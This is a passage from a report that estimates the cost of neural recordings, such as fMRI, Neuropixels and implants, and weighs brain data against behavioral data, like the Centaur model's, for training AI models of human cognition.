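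| UK Biobank imaging | £43 million | 2016–2025 | 100,000 people | About 10 minutes of fMRI each | Scans of the brain, heart and body |
| Natural Scenes Dataset | | | 8 people | 30 to 40 hours of 7-tesla fMRI each | Responses to thousands of photographs |
| Courtois NeuroMod | | | 6 people | Up to about 200 hours of fMRI each | Responses to films, games and other tasks |

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, was the first to fund MICrONS. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* describes three teams with separate five-year plans. The NIH later helped to pay, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, which is also the source of the cell counts.

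The International Brain Laboratory is a group of academic laboratories that recorded neurons in mice making the same simple decision. Two research charities, Wellcome in Britain and the Simons Foundation in the United States, started it together. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) gives the counts of neurons and regions, and Andre and colleagues give the neuron-hours for the same 139 mice.

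Enigma trains models on what animals see and do and how their neurons respond. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* says the team can use 64 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip rented for $2.50 an hour, a month of continuous training would cost about $115,000.

### Why whole-project budgets mislead

The simplest way to price a recording is to divide the project's funding by its output.

| Project and funding | Output | Result |
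|---|---|---|
| MICrONS, whole program | 53,000 neuron-hours | $1,900 per neuron-hour |
| MICrONS, contract for recording | 53,000 neuron-hours | $400 per neuron-hour |
| MICrONS, contract for recording | 10 mouse-hours | $2.1 million per mouse-hour |
| International Brain Laboratory | 800,000 neuron-hours | £12.50 per neuron-hour |
| Human Connectome Project | 2,200 person-hours of fMRI | $18,000 per person-hour |
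| UK Biobank imaging | 17,000 person-hours of fMRI | £2,600 per person-hour |

The figure of 53,000 neuron-hours is based on the assumption that the MICrONS team recorded each of the 76,000 cells for 42 minutes, the average length of its recordings. The first row includes the cost of all three teams' work, although only one team produced the dataset. For that team, GeekWire reported a $21 million contract for Baylor College of Medicine, which recorded the neurons, and $18.7 million for the Allen Institute, which sliced the tissue and mapped its wiring. Counting only Baylor's contract lowers the first row's price by almost 80 percent.

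Even $400 is far too high an estimate of what another neuron-hour would cost, because Baylor's money also paid for new methods, trial recordings and analysis. According to a later GeekWire article, the program had more than 150 researchers. If 150 of them had worked on it full time at $100,000 a year, their pay would have come to $75 million over five years. A team that repeated the recordings today could use the program's methods and would need far fewer people.

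Mistakes can also make a project look too cheap. The International Brain Laboratory's £10 million was its launch funding in 2017, and its map came out eight years later, so it probably had other funding too. The cost per neuron-hour also depends on what counts as a neuron. Software sorts the electrical impulses recorded by each probe into groups that seem to come from single cells, and the evidence for a single cell is stronger in some groups than in others. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), whose laboratory took part, describes a map of 75,000 analyzed neurons, an eighth of the 600,000 in the full count. Counting only those 75,000, a neuron-hour costs about £100.

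Dividing the budget of either of the two large fMRI surveys by its hours of fMRI overstates the price of an hour, because both budgets covered other work. The Human Connectome Project's money also paid for better scanners and methods, and for mapping the fibers that connect brain areas. UK Biobank spent only £430 per person, but most of each visit went to anatomical scans and scans of other organs.

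### Hourly prices and equipment

A more useful estimate separates fixed costs, which a project pays however much it records, from the marginal cost of each further hour:

cost per hour = fixed costs ÷ hours recorded + marginal cost per hour

Zanichelli and colleagues collected typical prices for equipment and for its use.

| Method | Equipment | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | $20,000 to $200,000 | $50 to $200 an hour |
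| fMRI | More than $10 million for a 7-tesla scanner | About $1,000 an hour |
| Two-photon calcium imaging | More than $500,000 | $20 to $100 an hour |
| Electrode arrays in animals | More than $250,000 for a high-density or wireless system | $500 to $2,000 per array, plus $1,000 to $3,000 for surgery on each animal |

MEG usually costs more than EEG because it needs a magnetically shielded room, and most systems also cool their sensors with liquid helium.

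The cost of an hour of recording can depend as much on how many hours the scanner runs as on its purchase price. A $10 million scanner that runs for 2,000 hours a year over ten years costs $500 an hour, before staff and electricity. At 500 hours a year, it costs $2,000 an hour. Universities publish hourly prices on rate cards and often charge their own researchers less than outside companies. If a donor or a grant bought the scanner, the internal rate may not include the purchase price, which makes it a poor basis for the budget of a company planning to buy its own scanners.

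At $1,000 an hour, repeating the roughly 280 hours of scanning in the Natural Scenes Dataset would cost about $280,000, and scanning six people for 200 hours each would cost $1.2 million. These sums leave out recruitment, payments to participants and analysis. They are still small compared with the budgets of the broad surveys, so a developer could afford many more long recordings of a few people.

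Calcium imaging costs even less per neuron. The recordings behind OmniMouse took roughly 650 hours and yielded 4.6 million neuron-hours. At $20 to $100 an hour, the microscope time would cost $13,000 to $65,000. Surgery on 73 mice at $1,000 to $3,000 each would add $73,000 to $219,000. Most of the cost was probably paying the scientists who prepared the animals, ran the experiments and processed the images.

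### The price of a mouse recorded with Neuropixels

One Neuropixels order form lists a box of five standard 2.0 probes at €7,500 for single-shank probes or €8,250 for multi-shank probes, and a data acquisition system at €3,600. A later form lists five of the newer "QB" probes at €20,000. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, an industry newsletter, quotes Patrick Mineault as saying that next-generation Neuropixels raised Enigma's throughput fourfold.

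Suppose a laboratory records each mouse for six hours in total and uses each probe in four mice. The probe prices are from the order forms, converted at $1.15 to the euro, and the surgery cost is the middle of the range above. The staff time and neuron counts are invented, with the newer probe recording four times as many neurons.

| Cost per mouse | Standard probe | Newer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | $2,000 | $2,000 |
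| Training and handling, 40 hours at $50 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Share of the probe | $475 | $1,150 |
| Total | $4,475 | $5,150 |
| Neurons recorded | 200 | 800 |
| Neuron-hours | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Cost per neuron-hour | $3.70 | $1.10 |

The newer probe costs more than twice as much as the standard one but cuts the price of a neuron-hour by about 70 percent, because the same surgery and training yield four times as many neurons. Making the standard probe free would cut that price by only 11 percent, so recording more neurons from each trained animal saves much more than buying cheaper electrodes.

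Probes have not become steadily cheaper, either. An earlier Neuropixels form listed the box of multishank probes at €7,500 and the acquisition system at €2,900, so the later prices are 10 and 24 percent higher. The later prices may still be lower than a commercial supplier would charge, since HHMI, one of the nonprofit funders, says the developers aimed from the start to supply as many laboratories as possible at the lowest possible cost.

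The price of a device can rise when its subsidy shrinks. According to CAMBER's *Myomatrix Array Pricing*, NIH funding let CAMBER give laboratories hundreds of its electrode arrays for recording muscles for free. Since January 2026, laboratories have had to pay for the arrays, although the NIH still subsidizes the price.

### What dominates the cost of a human hour

None of these electrode prices applies to human recording. According to the Neuropixels order forms, the probes are not manufactured or approved for human use. Human devices must meet much stricter sterility and safety standards, but surgery and clinical staff still usually cost more than the electrodes. Three examples with invented prices show how much the cost depends on the setting.

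Recording in an operating room is expensive because everyone there has to wait for it. At $40 a minute, the nine 20-minute recordings assumed earlier for the San Francisco speech study would have added $7,200 of operating-room time, excluding surgeons' fees. That is about $31 for each of the 230 neuron-hours recorded, more than eight times the cost in the example of the mouse with a standard probe.

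On an epilepsy ward, the price depends mostly on who pays for the bed. The average patient in Han and colleagues' dataset contributed six days of recording. If a day in hospital costs $3,000, those six days cost $18,000, or $125 per recorded hour. But patients need that stay for their treatment, so a research team may only have to pay for obtaining consent, saving the signals and removing names. That might take 12 hours of staff time per patient, which at $50 an hour adds about $4 per recorded hour. The $4 price applies only as long as suitable patients are available. Recording more hours than treatment requires would mean paying the $125 price and justifying the extra risk to the patient.

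For long-term implants, the cost per hour depends mostly on how many hours each person records. Suppose surgery, the device and medical follow-up cost $200,000 per person, and technical support costs $30,000 a year.

| Use of the implant | Total hours | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours a day at home for three years | 4,380 | $66 |
| Four hours a day at home, but the implant fails after one year | 1,460 | $158 |
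| Eight hours a week in the laboratory for three years | 1,248 | $232 |

An implant that people use at home all day could therefore record an hour of brain activity for less than an fMRI scanner, even though it requires brain surgery. This comparison excludes the cost of developing the device and testing it in clinical trials, which a company has to recover from relatively few users. It also assumes that the recordings come from people who wanted the implant for medical reasons. A project that needed electrodes in other brain areas would have to pay for the operations itself, if an ethics committee allowed them.

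### The stock of public recordings

Before paying for new recordings, a developer can use existing ones. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues counted about 100,000 hours of neural data in free archives and large public datasets. Most of the hours came from intracranial EEG in epilepsy patients. The 3.3 million neuron-hours from animals are much more concentrated in a few datasets. In DANDI, a large archive of recordings from individual laboratories, the ten largest datasets held more than 94 percent of all neuron-hours. Most of those ten datasets came from zebrafish and mice, and one came from macaques.

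The total can therefore jump when one large project releases its data. If all of OmniMouse's recordings became public and none were already in the 2024 count, the total would rise from 3.3 million to 7.9 million neuron-hours. All the added data would come from the visual cortex of mice watching a screen.

DANDI has kept growing. It listed 554 datasets in April 2026, and DANDI Archive's *DANDI Backup Status* (2025) gives its size as about 868 terabytes in December 2025, but bytes are a poor guide to the amount of recording.

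How much EEG is publicly available depends on how strictly one defines "public". *EEGDash Corpus* (2026) examined the 61,415 hours used to train an EEG model called REVE. About 50,000 of those hours come from four clinical archives that require users to register or sign a data agreement. EEGDash's corpus, which has no such requirements, contains about 14,000 hours, or 23 percent of REVE's total.

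Those 14,000 hours nevertheless contain about 79 percent as many tokens as REVE's collection, because the model processes each electrode separately and the public recordings have more electrodes on average. At $50 to $200 an hour, recording them again would cost $0.7 to $2.8 million. As in DANDI, most of the hours come from a few sources. One experiment, PEERS, in which people memorized and recalled lists of words, accounts for 65 percent of them. A model trained on this corpus would therefore be trained mostly on the brain activity of people remembering words.

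Storing recordings is cheap compared with making them. NIH RePORTER's *DANDI* lists a $1.9 million award for fiscal 2024, in a project that runs until 2029. At the International Brain Laboratory's rough price of £12.50 per neuron-hour, recording 3.3 million neuron-hours again would cost about £41 million. Someone also has to convert the recordings to a common format and describe what the animal was doing, and laboratories rarely have staff to do this for other people's benefit. The Transmitter's *Accepting "the bitter lesson" and embracing the brain's complexity* says that too much data remains on individual laboratories' hard drives, and that nobody has settled who will pay to store and curate large archives.

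### Which costs fall with scale

Fixed costs per hour fall fastest as the amount of recording grows. The first user of a new spike-sorting program or data format pays for its development, while the hundredth pays almost nothing. A microscope costs less per hour if two shifts use it instead of one. Automated training can similarly reduce the labor cost per mouse, because one technician can watch many mice learning in separate boxes but can train only a few by hand.

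Automated surgery can lower only part of the cost of a human implant. A robot may place electrodes faster and more consistently than a surgeon, but the patient still needs scans, an anesthetic, a hospital bed and years of follow-up. If placing the electrodes cost $20,000 of the $200,000 in the earlier example, a robot that did it for free would lower the total by 10 percent.

Participants' time sets a minimum price for recordings of healthy people. Suppose an hour of laboratory EEG costs $100: $45 for a technician, $30 for equipment and rooms, and $25 for the participant. A $500 headset that people put on themselves at home and use for 500 hours would cut the technician, equipment and room costs to about $1 an hour. The participant would still want $25, so a million hours would cost about $26 million, of which $25 million would go to participants. Researchers could pay less if people recorded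 themselves during work they were already doing, but the researchers would then have little control over the tasks.

Recording in bulk also can't much reduce the cost of adding new tasks, because each one needs its own design, training and data checks. If the hundredth hour of the same task adds little value, a falling price per hour may give a false impression of progress.

### The case for pooled programs

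The International Brain Laboratory is the clearest example of sharing fixed costs. Simons Foundation's *International brain lab* argues that no single laboratory can make full use of the newest tools, and that separate laboratories produce results that are hard to compare or reproduce. Wellcome's grant record, in 360Giving's *International Brain Laboratory*, makes the same case for having 20 laboratories study one behavior together. The members adopted the same equipment, task and software, an approach that the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre compares to the particle physics laboratory CERN and the Human Genome Project.

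The group has since begun to take project proposals from outside scientists, as an observatory does. According to the Simons Foundation's *International Brain Laboratory Accepting Applications for New Collaborative Projects* (2025), the group now has 22 laboratories in six countries and wants new partners, who will get help from its central team of engineers. New partners don't have to build their own software and procedures, and their recordings should be easier to combine with the existing ones.

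The Transmitter article proposes going further, with shared archives, shared computers and professional software developers. It argues that training the largest models would require more computing than any one laboratory or institute could afford, and that a team of engineers would do the work better than graduate students who each write their own scripts.

All 139 mice did the same wheel-turning task, which made their recordings comparable but also repetitive, a disadvantage for training a general model. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* warns that simple tasks in animals with their heads held still probably miss much of the complexity of natural behavior. A better observatory for training such a model would standardize the equipment, file formats and quality checks but vary the tasks as much as possible. That would cost more per hour than repeating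 one task.

### Public and philanthropic money

In the United States, much of this work depends on the BRAIN Initiative, the NIH's program for tools and studies that show how brain circuits work. Its budget fell from $680 million in fiscal 2023 to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. Part of the money came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law whose scheduled payments ran only until fiscal 2026. Unless Congress replaces those payments from its regular annual budget, the program will shrink further.

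Only some of the remaining money goes to recordings. In 2023 the NINDS, the NIH institute for neurological disorders, announced 11 grants worth $150 million over five years for BRAIN CONNECTS, which maps the brain's wiring rather than recording its activity.

Philanthropists have also promised large sums, with similar limits. The Astera Institute has committed more than $1 billion over ten years, according to *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, but this covers research, fellowships and investments in general. GeekWire reports that the Allen Institute's new Brain Health Accelerator has $400 million over 14 years to develop treatments for brain diseases. Half comes from a fund set up by Paul Allen's estate and a quarter from Jeff Bezos's family.

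The Simons Foundation's ten-year collaboration on how brains respond to opportunities to act comes closer to what modelers need. It will receive $8 million a year, according to Stanford Medicine's *Unraveling mysteries of human behavior*. If the collaboration spent everything on recordings at the International Brain Laboratory's average price, it could add about 500,000 neuron-hours a year and would need almost seven years to match the public stock of 2024. At the newer probe's example price of $1.10 per neuron-hour, the same money would buy more than 7 million neuron-hours a year but leave nothing for designing experiments or analyzing the results.

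## Deciding between neural data and more behavioral data

The same $8 million a year could pay for 320,000 hours of behavioral data, at the earlier example rate of $25 per participant-hour. Participants could make choices, play games or talk through a problem while a camera tracked their eyes. Neural data is therefore worth buying only if it would improve a model more than the extra behavioral data would, or if it provides information that behavior can't.

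### Mental processes that leave few traces

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that some brain functions, which they call "cognitive dark matter", shape what people do but are very hard to infer from behavior. Their examples are metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, abductive reasoning (coming up with a new explanation for observations), social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. For instance, a mathematician may abandon three approaches before finding a proof, but publish only the proof. A model trained on published proofs is given no data on how she noticed that the first three approaches were failing.

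Brain activity produces the text and images that developers train on, as well as other behavior that they rarely use, such as eye movements. Many different brains could have produced the same text, as in the earlier diary example, and recording brain activity directly would rule out some of them.

The evidence that current models lack these functions is mostly indirect. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola asked three leading models from late 2025 to write a web app for practicing checkmate in one move. The models often wrote good code for the board but set up illegal positions. In a longer session, a coding agent kept using a failing strategy, although it could have checked the positions with a chess library it had already imported.

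They also compared how fast success falls as tasks get longer. On tasks ten times as long as those a model or a person completes half the time, their fitted curves give current models about 4 percent success and people about 20 percent. They suspect that people do better because they notice and correct their own errors. Even so, the length of task that models complete half the time grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, without the curve changing shape.

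Neither result shows that brain recordings would supply what is missing, and models have closed some of these gaps without them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* cites the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test how quickly a solver works out unfamiliar rules, as evidence that models lack flexibility. People solve ARC-AGI-3 completely, while the best model scored 0.5 percent at its launch in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, and there is no sign that brain recordings played any part in the result.

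Mineault, Griffiths and Escola sorted the tasks in 21 intensive brain-imaging datasets by how well AI already performs the abilities involved. Most of the tasks involved vision and language, which AI handles best. Neuroscientists also study planning, self-control and social reasoning, but usually in short experiments designed to test one hypothesis. Training a model on today's large datasets would therefore mostly teach it about things it can already do.

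Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, makes a broader case for brain data, though he works at a neurotechnology company and so has a commercial interest in the answer. He agrees that it makes little sense to reconstruct text from brain data when text is so cheap. He would save scarce recordings for a few valuable steps, such as replacing people's ratings of a model's answers with signals from their brains, or guiding a model's reasoning with recordings of people reasoning.

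### Cheaper ways to see the process

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola propose two other kinds of data alongside neural recordings, and both cost much less. The first comes from cognitive models, which are small mathematical theories of how people perform a task. A standard one for learning from rewards is the Rescorla–Wagner model:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Suppose someone values a slot machine at 0.5 and has a learning rate α of 0.5. If they win a reward of 1, their new value for the machine is 0.75. Researchers estimate α from the person's choices, then calculate the hidden values on every trial. A developer could train an AI model to predict those values as well as the choices, without recording any neurons. But if people don't learn this way, the calculated values will be wrong, however many choices the researchers collect.

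The second kind is process-tracing data, which records how people arrive at an answer. Eye tracking shows which options they looked at and in what order. In think-aloud studies, people describe each step as they work. These methods also have gaps, because people can describe only the steps they notice, and someone can stare at one option while thinking about another. Still, asking people how sure they are is far cheaper than decoding their confidence from a scan.

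Neural data has to add something to what behavioral data already provides. Nobody knows how much neural data that would take, because there are no scaling laws yet for training AI on it, as Mineault, Griffiths and Escola acknowledge. They suggest collecting about 500 well-labeled hours before deciding whether to collect far more. That number comes from the size of datasets that many neuroscientists have reused, so it can't be used to predict how much a model would improve.

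### What a model can learn from behavior alone

The strongest evidence for relying on behavior is Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. To build its training data, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, rewrote 160 published experiments as text. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in about 254 million tokens. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the experiment.

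Fine-tuning took about five days on a single A100 chip, which would cost about $300 at $2.50 an hour. Collecting the behavioral data cost much more, but other researchers had already paid for it. If each participant spent half an hour and cost $25 an hour, the whole dataset would cost about $750,000, as much as 750 hours of fMRI scanning.

The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, which are lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. A model that gives each of two options a 50% probability scores 0.69.

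| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialized cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in every experiment but one. Its uncertainty about a choice also predicted how long people took to make it.

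Training on behavior even made the network's internal activity better at predicting brain scans. In fMRI recordings that Binz and colleagues used of 94 people, who each made 300 choices in a learning task, Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's. On scans of people reading sentences, the correlation improved by only 0.007, which was barely statistically significant.

Behavioral datasets are also growing quickly. A successor, Psych-201, has about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. The study covered in that article found that the training that makes language models helpful also makes them worse at imitating people. A developer might therefore get a more human-like model at no extra cost by starting from a version without that training.

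### Does Centaur behave like a person?

Predicting someone's next choice is much easier than behaving like them. Suppose a person repeats their previous choice on 90 of 100 trials. A model that always predicts a repeat is right on 90 percent of trials, but if it has to make all the choices itself, it never switches.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of gap in Centaur. In one task, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly and in some runs never switched. In another task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur did not reproduce this difference, although the task was in its training data. It also made many more errors than people did on a card-sorting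 test outside its training data.

Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur passed a similar test on the second of these tasks. It earned about as many points as people did (54.1 compared with 52.8) and showed a similar tendency to explore uncertain options. Both results can be correct because the two groups measured different things, and matching people's average reward is a weaker requirement than matching how their choices change from trial to trial.

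Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions. On the four tasks where it did best, they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four. When they deleted everything except the sequence of past choices, it still beat the cognitive models on two. It probably exploits regularities such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. But its predictions were significantly better with the original text, so it also uses some of the context. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, an earlier preprint, reached a similar conclusion after removing only the crucial parts of the instructions.

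Other critics object to the claim that Centaur is a step toward a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a path toward a model of behavior without cognition. Science (2025) reported complaints that Centaur recalls too many digits and has superhuman reaction times. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models, given a description of one well-known learning task, came close to Centaur's results on it without fine-tuning. Models without that fine-tuning could also match brain scans well. Some critics still value the data, and *Centaur: A model without a theory* calls Psych-101 a valuable resource.

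There is some evidence that Centaur's simulated behavior is useful despite these faults. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from experiments on Centaur, each with 25 synthetic participants. The study then tested the theories on ten human experiments and reports that they can generalize to people. The full run took about 24 hours on one chip.

Most of these criticisms don't support buying neural data, because the critics found the faults by looking at behavior. People's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left is visible in their behavior, so a developer could try to teach it by training on whole sequences instead of single predictions. It is harder to tell from behavior whether Centaur reaches its answers the way people do. Brain recordings could help, but Da Pelo and colleagues warn that a network and a brain may look alike only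 because both are responding to the same task.

### An exchange rate between brain samples and labels

In *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026) calculate how many ordinary training examples a brain recording can replace. They use a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a list of d_x numbers, such as the 4,096 pixels of a 64-by-64 picture. The correct label is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise with variance σ². The recorded part of the brain responds to only d_ℓ combinations of the input numbers, and the recording adds more noise.

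Training first uses n_B brain samples, each a picture paired with the brain's response to it, to identify which combinations of pixels the brain responds to. It then fits the model's weights to n_T labeled pictures, penalizing any weights outside those combinations. The trained model takes only a picture as input.

Brain data helps mostly by showing the learner what it can ignore, which leaves it less to estimate. Without brain data, the learner must estimate 4,096 weights, with an error of roughly σ² × 4,096 ÷ n_T. If it knew that only 410 combinations mattered, the error would be a tenth as large for the same number of labels.

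The brain may also ignore something the task needs. Lewis and colleagues call this misalignment and measure it by m, the length of the part of the true weights that lies outside the brain's combinations. The true weights have length 1 in their examples, so m² is the share of the label's predictable variance that the recordings miss. In their main example, m is 0.05, so the recordings miss only 0.25 percent of that variance.

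The exchange rate ρ is the number of extra labels that each brain sample replaces at equal test error:

error(n_B, n_T) = error(0, n_T + ρ × n_B)

When the learner already has many labels, the rate is approximately

ρ = [(d_x − d_ℓ) ÷ d_x] × σ² ÷ [n_B × m² ÷ (d_x − d_ℓ) + δ]

Here δ measures how hard it is to learn the relevant features from the recordings. The rate is high when labels are noisy and recordings are clean. It falls as n_B grows, because the first recordings provide most of the information available from the brain.

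The total value of the recordings, v = ρ × n_B, approaches a limit:

v = σ² × (d_x − d_ℓ)² ÷ (d_x × m²)

The limit exists because the hint from brain data is unnecessary once there are enough labels. Assuming that the other 3,686 weights are zero adds an error of m². Estimating them from labels instead adds an error of σ² × 3,686 ÷ n_T, which is smaller than m² once n_T is large enough.

In an example based on visual fMRI, Lewis and colleagues assume 4,096 pixels, 410 brain combinations and one brain sample every two seconds. They don't state σ², but it can be derived from their other settings. The picture accounts for 40 percent of the variance in a voxel, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. They set the ratio for labels at a tenth of that, which makes σ² about 15. δ is then about 0.54, and the limit is about 20 million labels. Another reading of their appendix gives a σ²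 of about 6, which would lower the limit to 8 million.

The table applies the formula with a σ² of 15.

| Hours of fMRI | Brain samples | Labels replaced per sample, on average | Total labels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18,000 | 24 | 440,000 |
| 100 | 180,000 | 20 | 3.7 million |
| 1,000 | 1.8 million | 7.7 | 14 million |
| 10,000 | 18 million | 1.1 | 19 million |
| No limit | | | 20 million |

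The later hours of recording add much less than the average. After 1,000 hours, one more brain sample replaces only about 2.4 labels. The savings also become a smaller share of the total as the labeled dataset grows. If a developer has 100 million labels, not needing 14 million more would save 12 percent of the total, but with a billion labels it would save 1.4 percent.

Misalignment, m, affects the limit most because the formula squares it. If the recordings missed 25 percent of what the task needs instead of 0.25 percent, m would be 0.5 and the limit would fall from 20 million labels to 200,000. Nobody has measured m for a task such as planning or moral judgment. Lewis and colleagues say they deliberately chose settings that favor brain data.

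### When a brain sample is worth its price

A developer with a fixed budget has to compare the exchange rate with prices. If a label costs c_T and a brain sample costs c_B, Lewis and colleagues show that a large project should buy some brain data when F is greater than 1:

F = (c_T ÷ c_B) × [(d_x − d_ℓ) ÷ d_x] × (σ² ÷ δ)

Suppose σ² ÷ δ is 10 and the brain has one combination for every ten input dimensions. Then F is 9 × c_T ÷ c_B, so brain data is worth buying only if a brain sample costs less than nine labels. Under the fMRI settings above, which favor brain data more, the limit is about 25 labels.

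Real prices are well above both limits for simple tasks. Suppose a worker earns $15 an hour and labels a picture every two seconds, while a scanner costs about $1,000 an hour and also records a response every two seconds. A brain sample then costs about 67 times as much as a label, so the developer should buy only labels.

Expensive labels strengthen the case for brain data only modestly, because the expert's time in the scanner is expensive too. Suppose an expert paid $100 an hour needs a minute to label each case and a minute per case in the scanner. With scanner time included, a brain sample then costs 11 times as much as a label, which is just over the nine-label limit but within the 25-label one. Brain data is a clear bargain only when the useful brain response arrives much faster than the label, or when labels are hard to obtain at any price.

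Even when brain data pays, the best amount is limited. A developer should stop when one more sample costs as much as the labels it replaces, which happens at

n_B = δ × (d_x − d_ℓ) × (√F − 1) ÷ m²

(The published formula has √F − δ in place of δ × (√F − 1), but √F − δ doesn't fall to zero at the break-even point, where F is 1.) If a brain sample cost the same as a label, F would be 9 and the formula would give 1.6 million samples, or about 880 hours of fMRI. A larger budget for the same task would go almost entirely to labels.

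### How far to trust a linear theory

Brains and modern AI models are nonlinear, and real pictures don't have the simple statistics that the theory assumes. It also assumes that the learner knows in advance how many combinations the brain uses and how strongly to apply the penalty. Lewis and colleagues checked their formulas in simulations, but only with 8-dimensional inputs, because larger simulations were impractical. The formulas are therefore better for showing which factors matter than for budgeting a real project.

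The theory probably overstates the value of brain data for a pretrained model. Such a model has already learned to ignore most irrelevant variation in pictures, so brain data helps it less. If its features had 600 relevant dimensions instead of 4,096, and the brain still used 410 combinations, the limit would fall from 20 million labels to about 360,000.

The exchange rate could also understate the value of brain data for other purposes, because it measures only test error on one task with a known correct answer. A brain recording might teach a model several tasks at once, which the theory doesn't count. Some safety researchers mainly want brain data to make models solve problems in a more human-like way, and the theory doesn't count that either if the score stays the same.

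According to the theory, when datasets are large, brain data improves performance on unfamiliar inputs only by helping the model handle variation that the recorded brain ignores. The data is therefore worth more when the test contains more of that variation. For some adversarial inputs, the exchange rate can even be negative, meaning the brain data makes the model worse.

### Experiments with brain-trained networks

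Experiments have found mostly small gains in accuracy and robustness. Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva introduced brain-tuning for speech models in 2024, using fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. The tuned models were better at predicting new recordings from language areas and at several tasks that depend on meaning. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola cite later work in which brain-tuning helped audio and video models with semantic and social tasks.

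Speech models are a favorable case because they learn a great deal about sound, and the story-listening scans can add information about meaning that they lack. A large language model already captures far more about meaning than a speech model does, so the same recordings might improve it much less.

The work on robustness began with vision. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues showed pictures to mice and recorded thousands of neurons in visual cortex. They used a model like the digital twins described earlier to remove noise from the responses. They then trained an image classifier so that pictures producing similar activity in the mouse also produced similar activity in the classifier. It handled noisy pictures much better than an ordinary classifier and was harder to fool with adversarial changes, small alterations designed to cause a mistake.

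In 2020, Callie Federer and colleagues trained classifiers to match recordings from monkey visual cortex, and these also improved. Classifiers trained to match random data with the same overall statistics as the recordings improved too, so at least part of the gain came from a general constraint on the network rather than from how the monkeys' neurons responded to specific pictures. The theory of Lewis and colleagues similarly predicts that even completely misaligned brain data can help a little by discouraging extreme weights.

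In 2023, Li and several of the same colleagues found a simpler explanation for much of the robustness. Their brain-trained networks relied more on coarse patterns in a picture and less on fine detail, where many adversarial changes are made. Networks that other researchers had made robust through adversarial training (training on deliberately altered pictures) did the same. Blurring the pictures first also gave some protection. A developer who wants only this kind of robustness can get at least part of it without recording any neurons.

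These controls show that a gain over an ordinary network is only weak evidence that neural data helps, but they don't show that neural data is useless. The simulations described earlier suggest that noise in the recordings may be another reason real gains have been small.

### A fair comparison

The 500 hours that Mineault, Griffiths and Escola propose would be enough for a better test, if people spent them on planning, social reasoning or correcting their own mistakes. At $1,000 an hour, the scans would cost $500,000. A developer could give one copy of a model the scans and train other copies on alternatives:

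- the same people's choices, eye movements and spoken explanations, without the scans
- the scans matched with the wrong moments, to detect gains that come only from regularization
- $500,000 worth of extra behavior, which at $25 an hour would be 20,000 hours

The test should include tasks that are absent from all the training data, and a score for whether the model makes the same kinds of mistakes as people. If the copy with scans beat only the first two, the recordings would contain real information, but it would be cheaper to get elsewhere. If it also beat the third, the developer could repeat the test with 100 and 250 hours to get the first points on a scaling curve for brain data in these areas.

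## Estimating the total for a model of human cognition

Nobody seems to have published an estimate that adds up the hours of recording needed area by area, so this report calculates its own totals for the three scenarios below. The totals are rough estimates that combine figures given earlier with assumptions.

### A general model pooled from many people

The simplest formula for a general model is

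area-hours = cortical areas × hours per area

The number of areas comes from a map that Matthew Glasser and colleagues published in 2016. According to *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*, they averaged MRI scans of 210 healthy young adults and drew borders where the cortex changes sharply in thickness, myelin (the insulation around nerve fibers), connections or function. They found 180 areas in each hemisphere, 97 of which nobody had described before. For the hours per area, the formula uses the 26 hours projected for macaque V4:

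360 × 26 = 9,360 area-hours

Suppose each surgical patient provides two hours of recording from three areas at once, or six area-hours. The project would then need 1,560 patients, with each area recorded in 13 of them. At the earlier example price of $40 a minute, the extra operating-room time would cost about $7.5 million.

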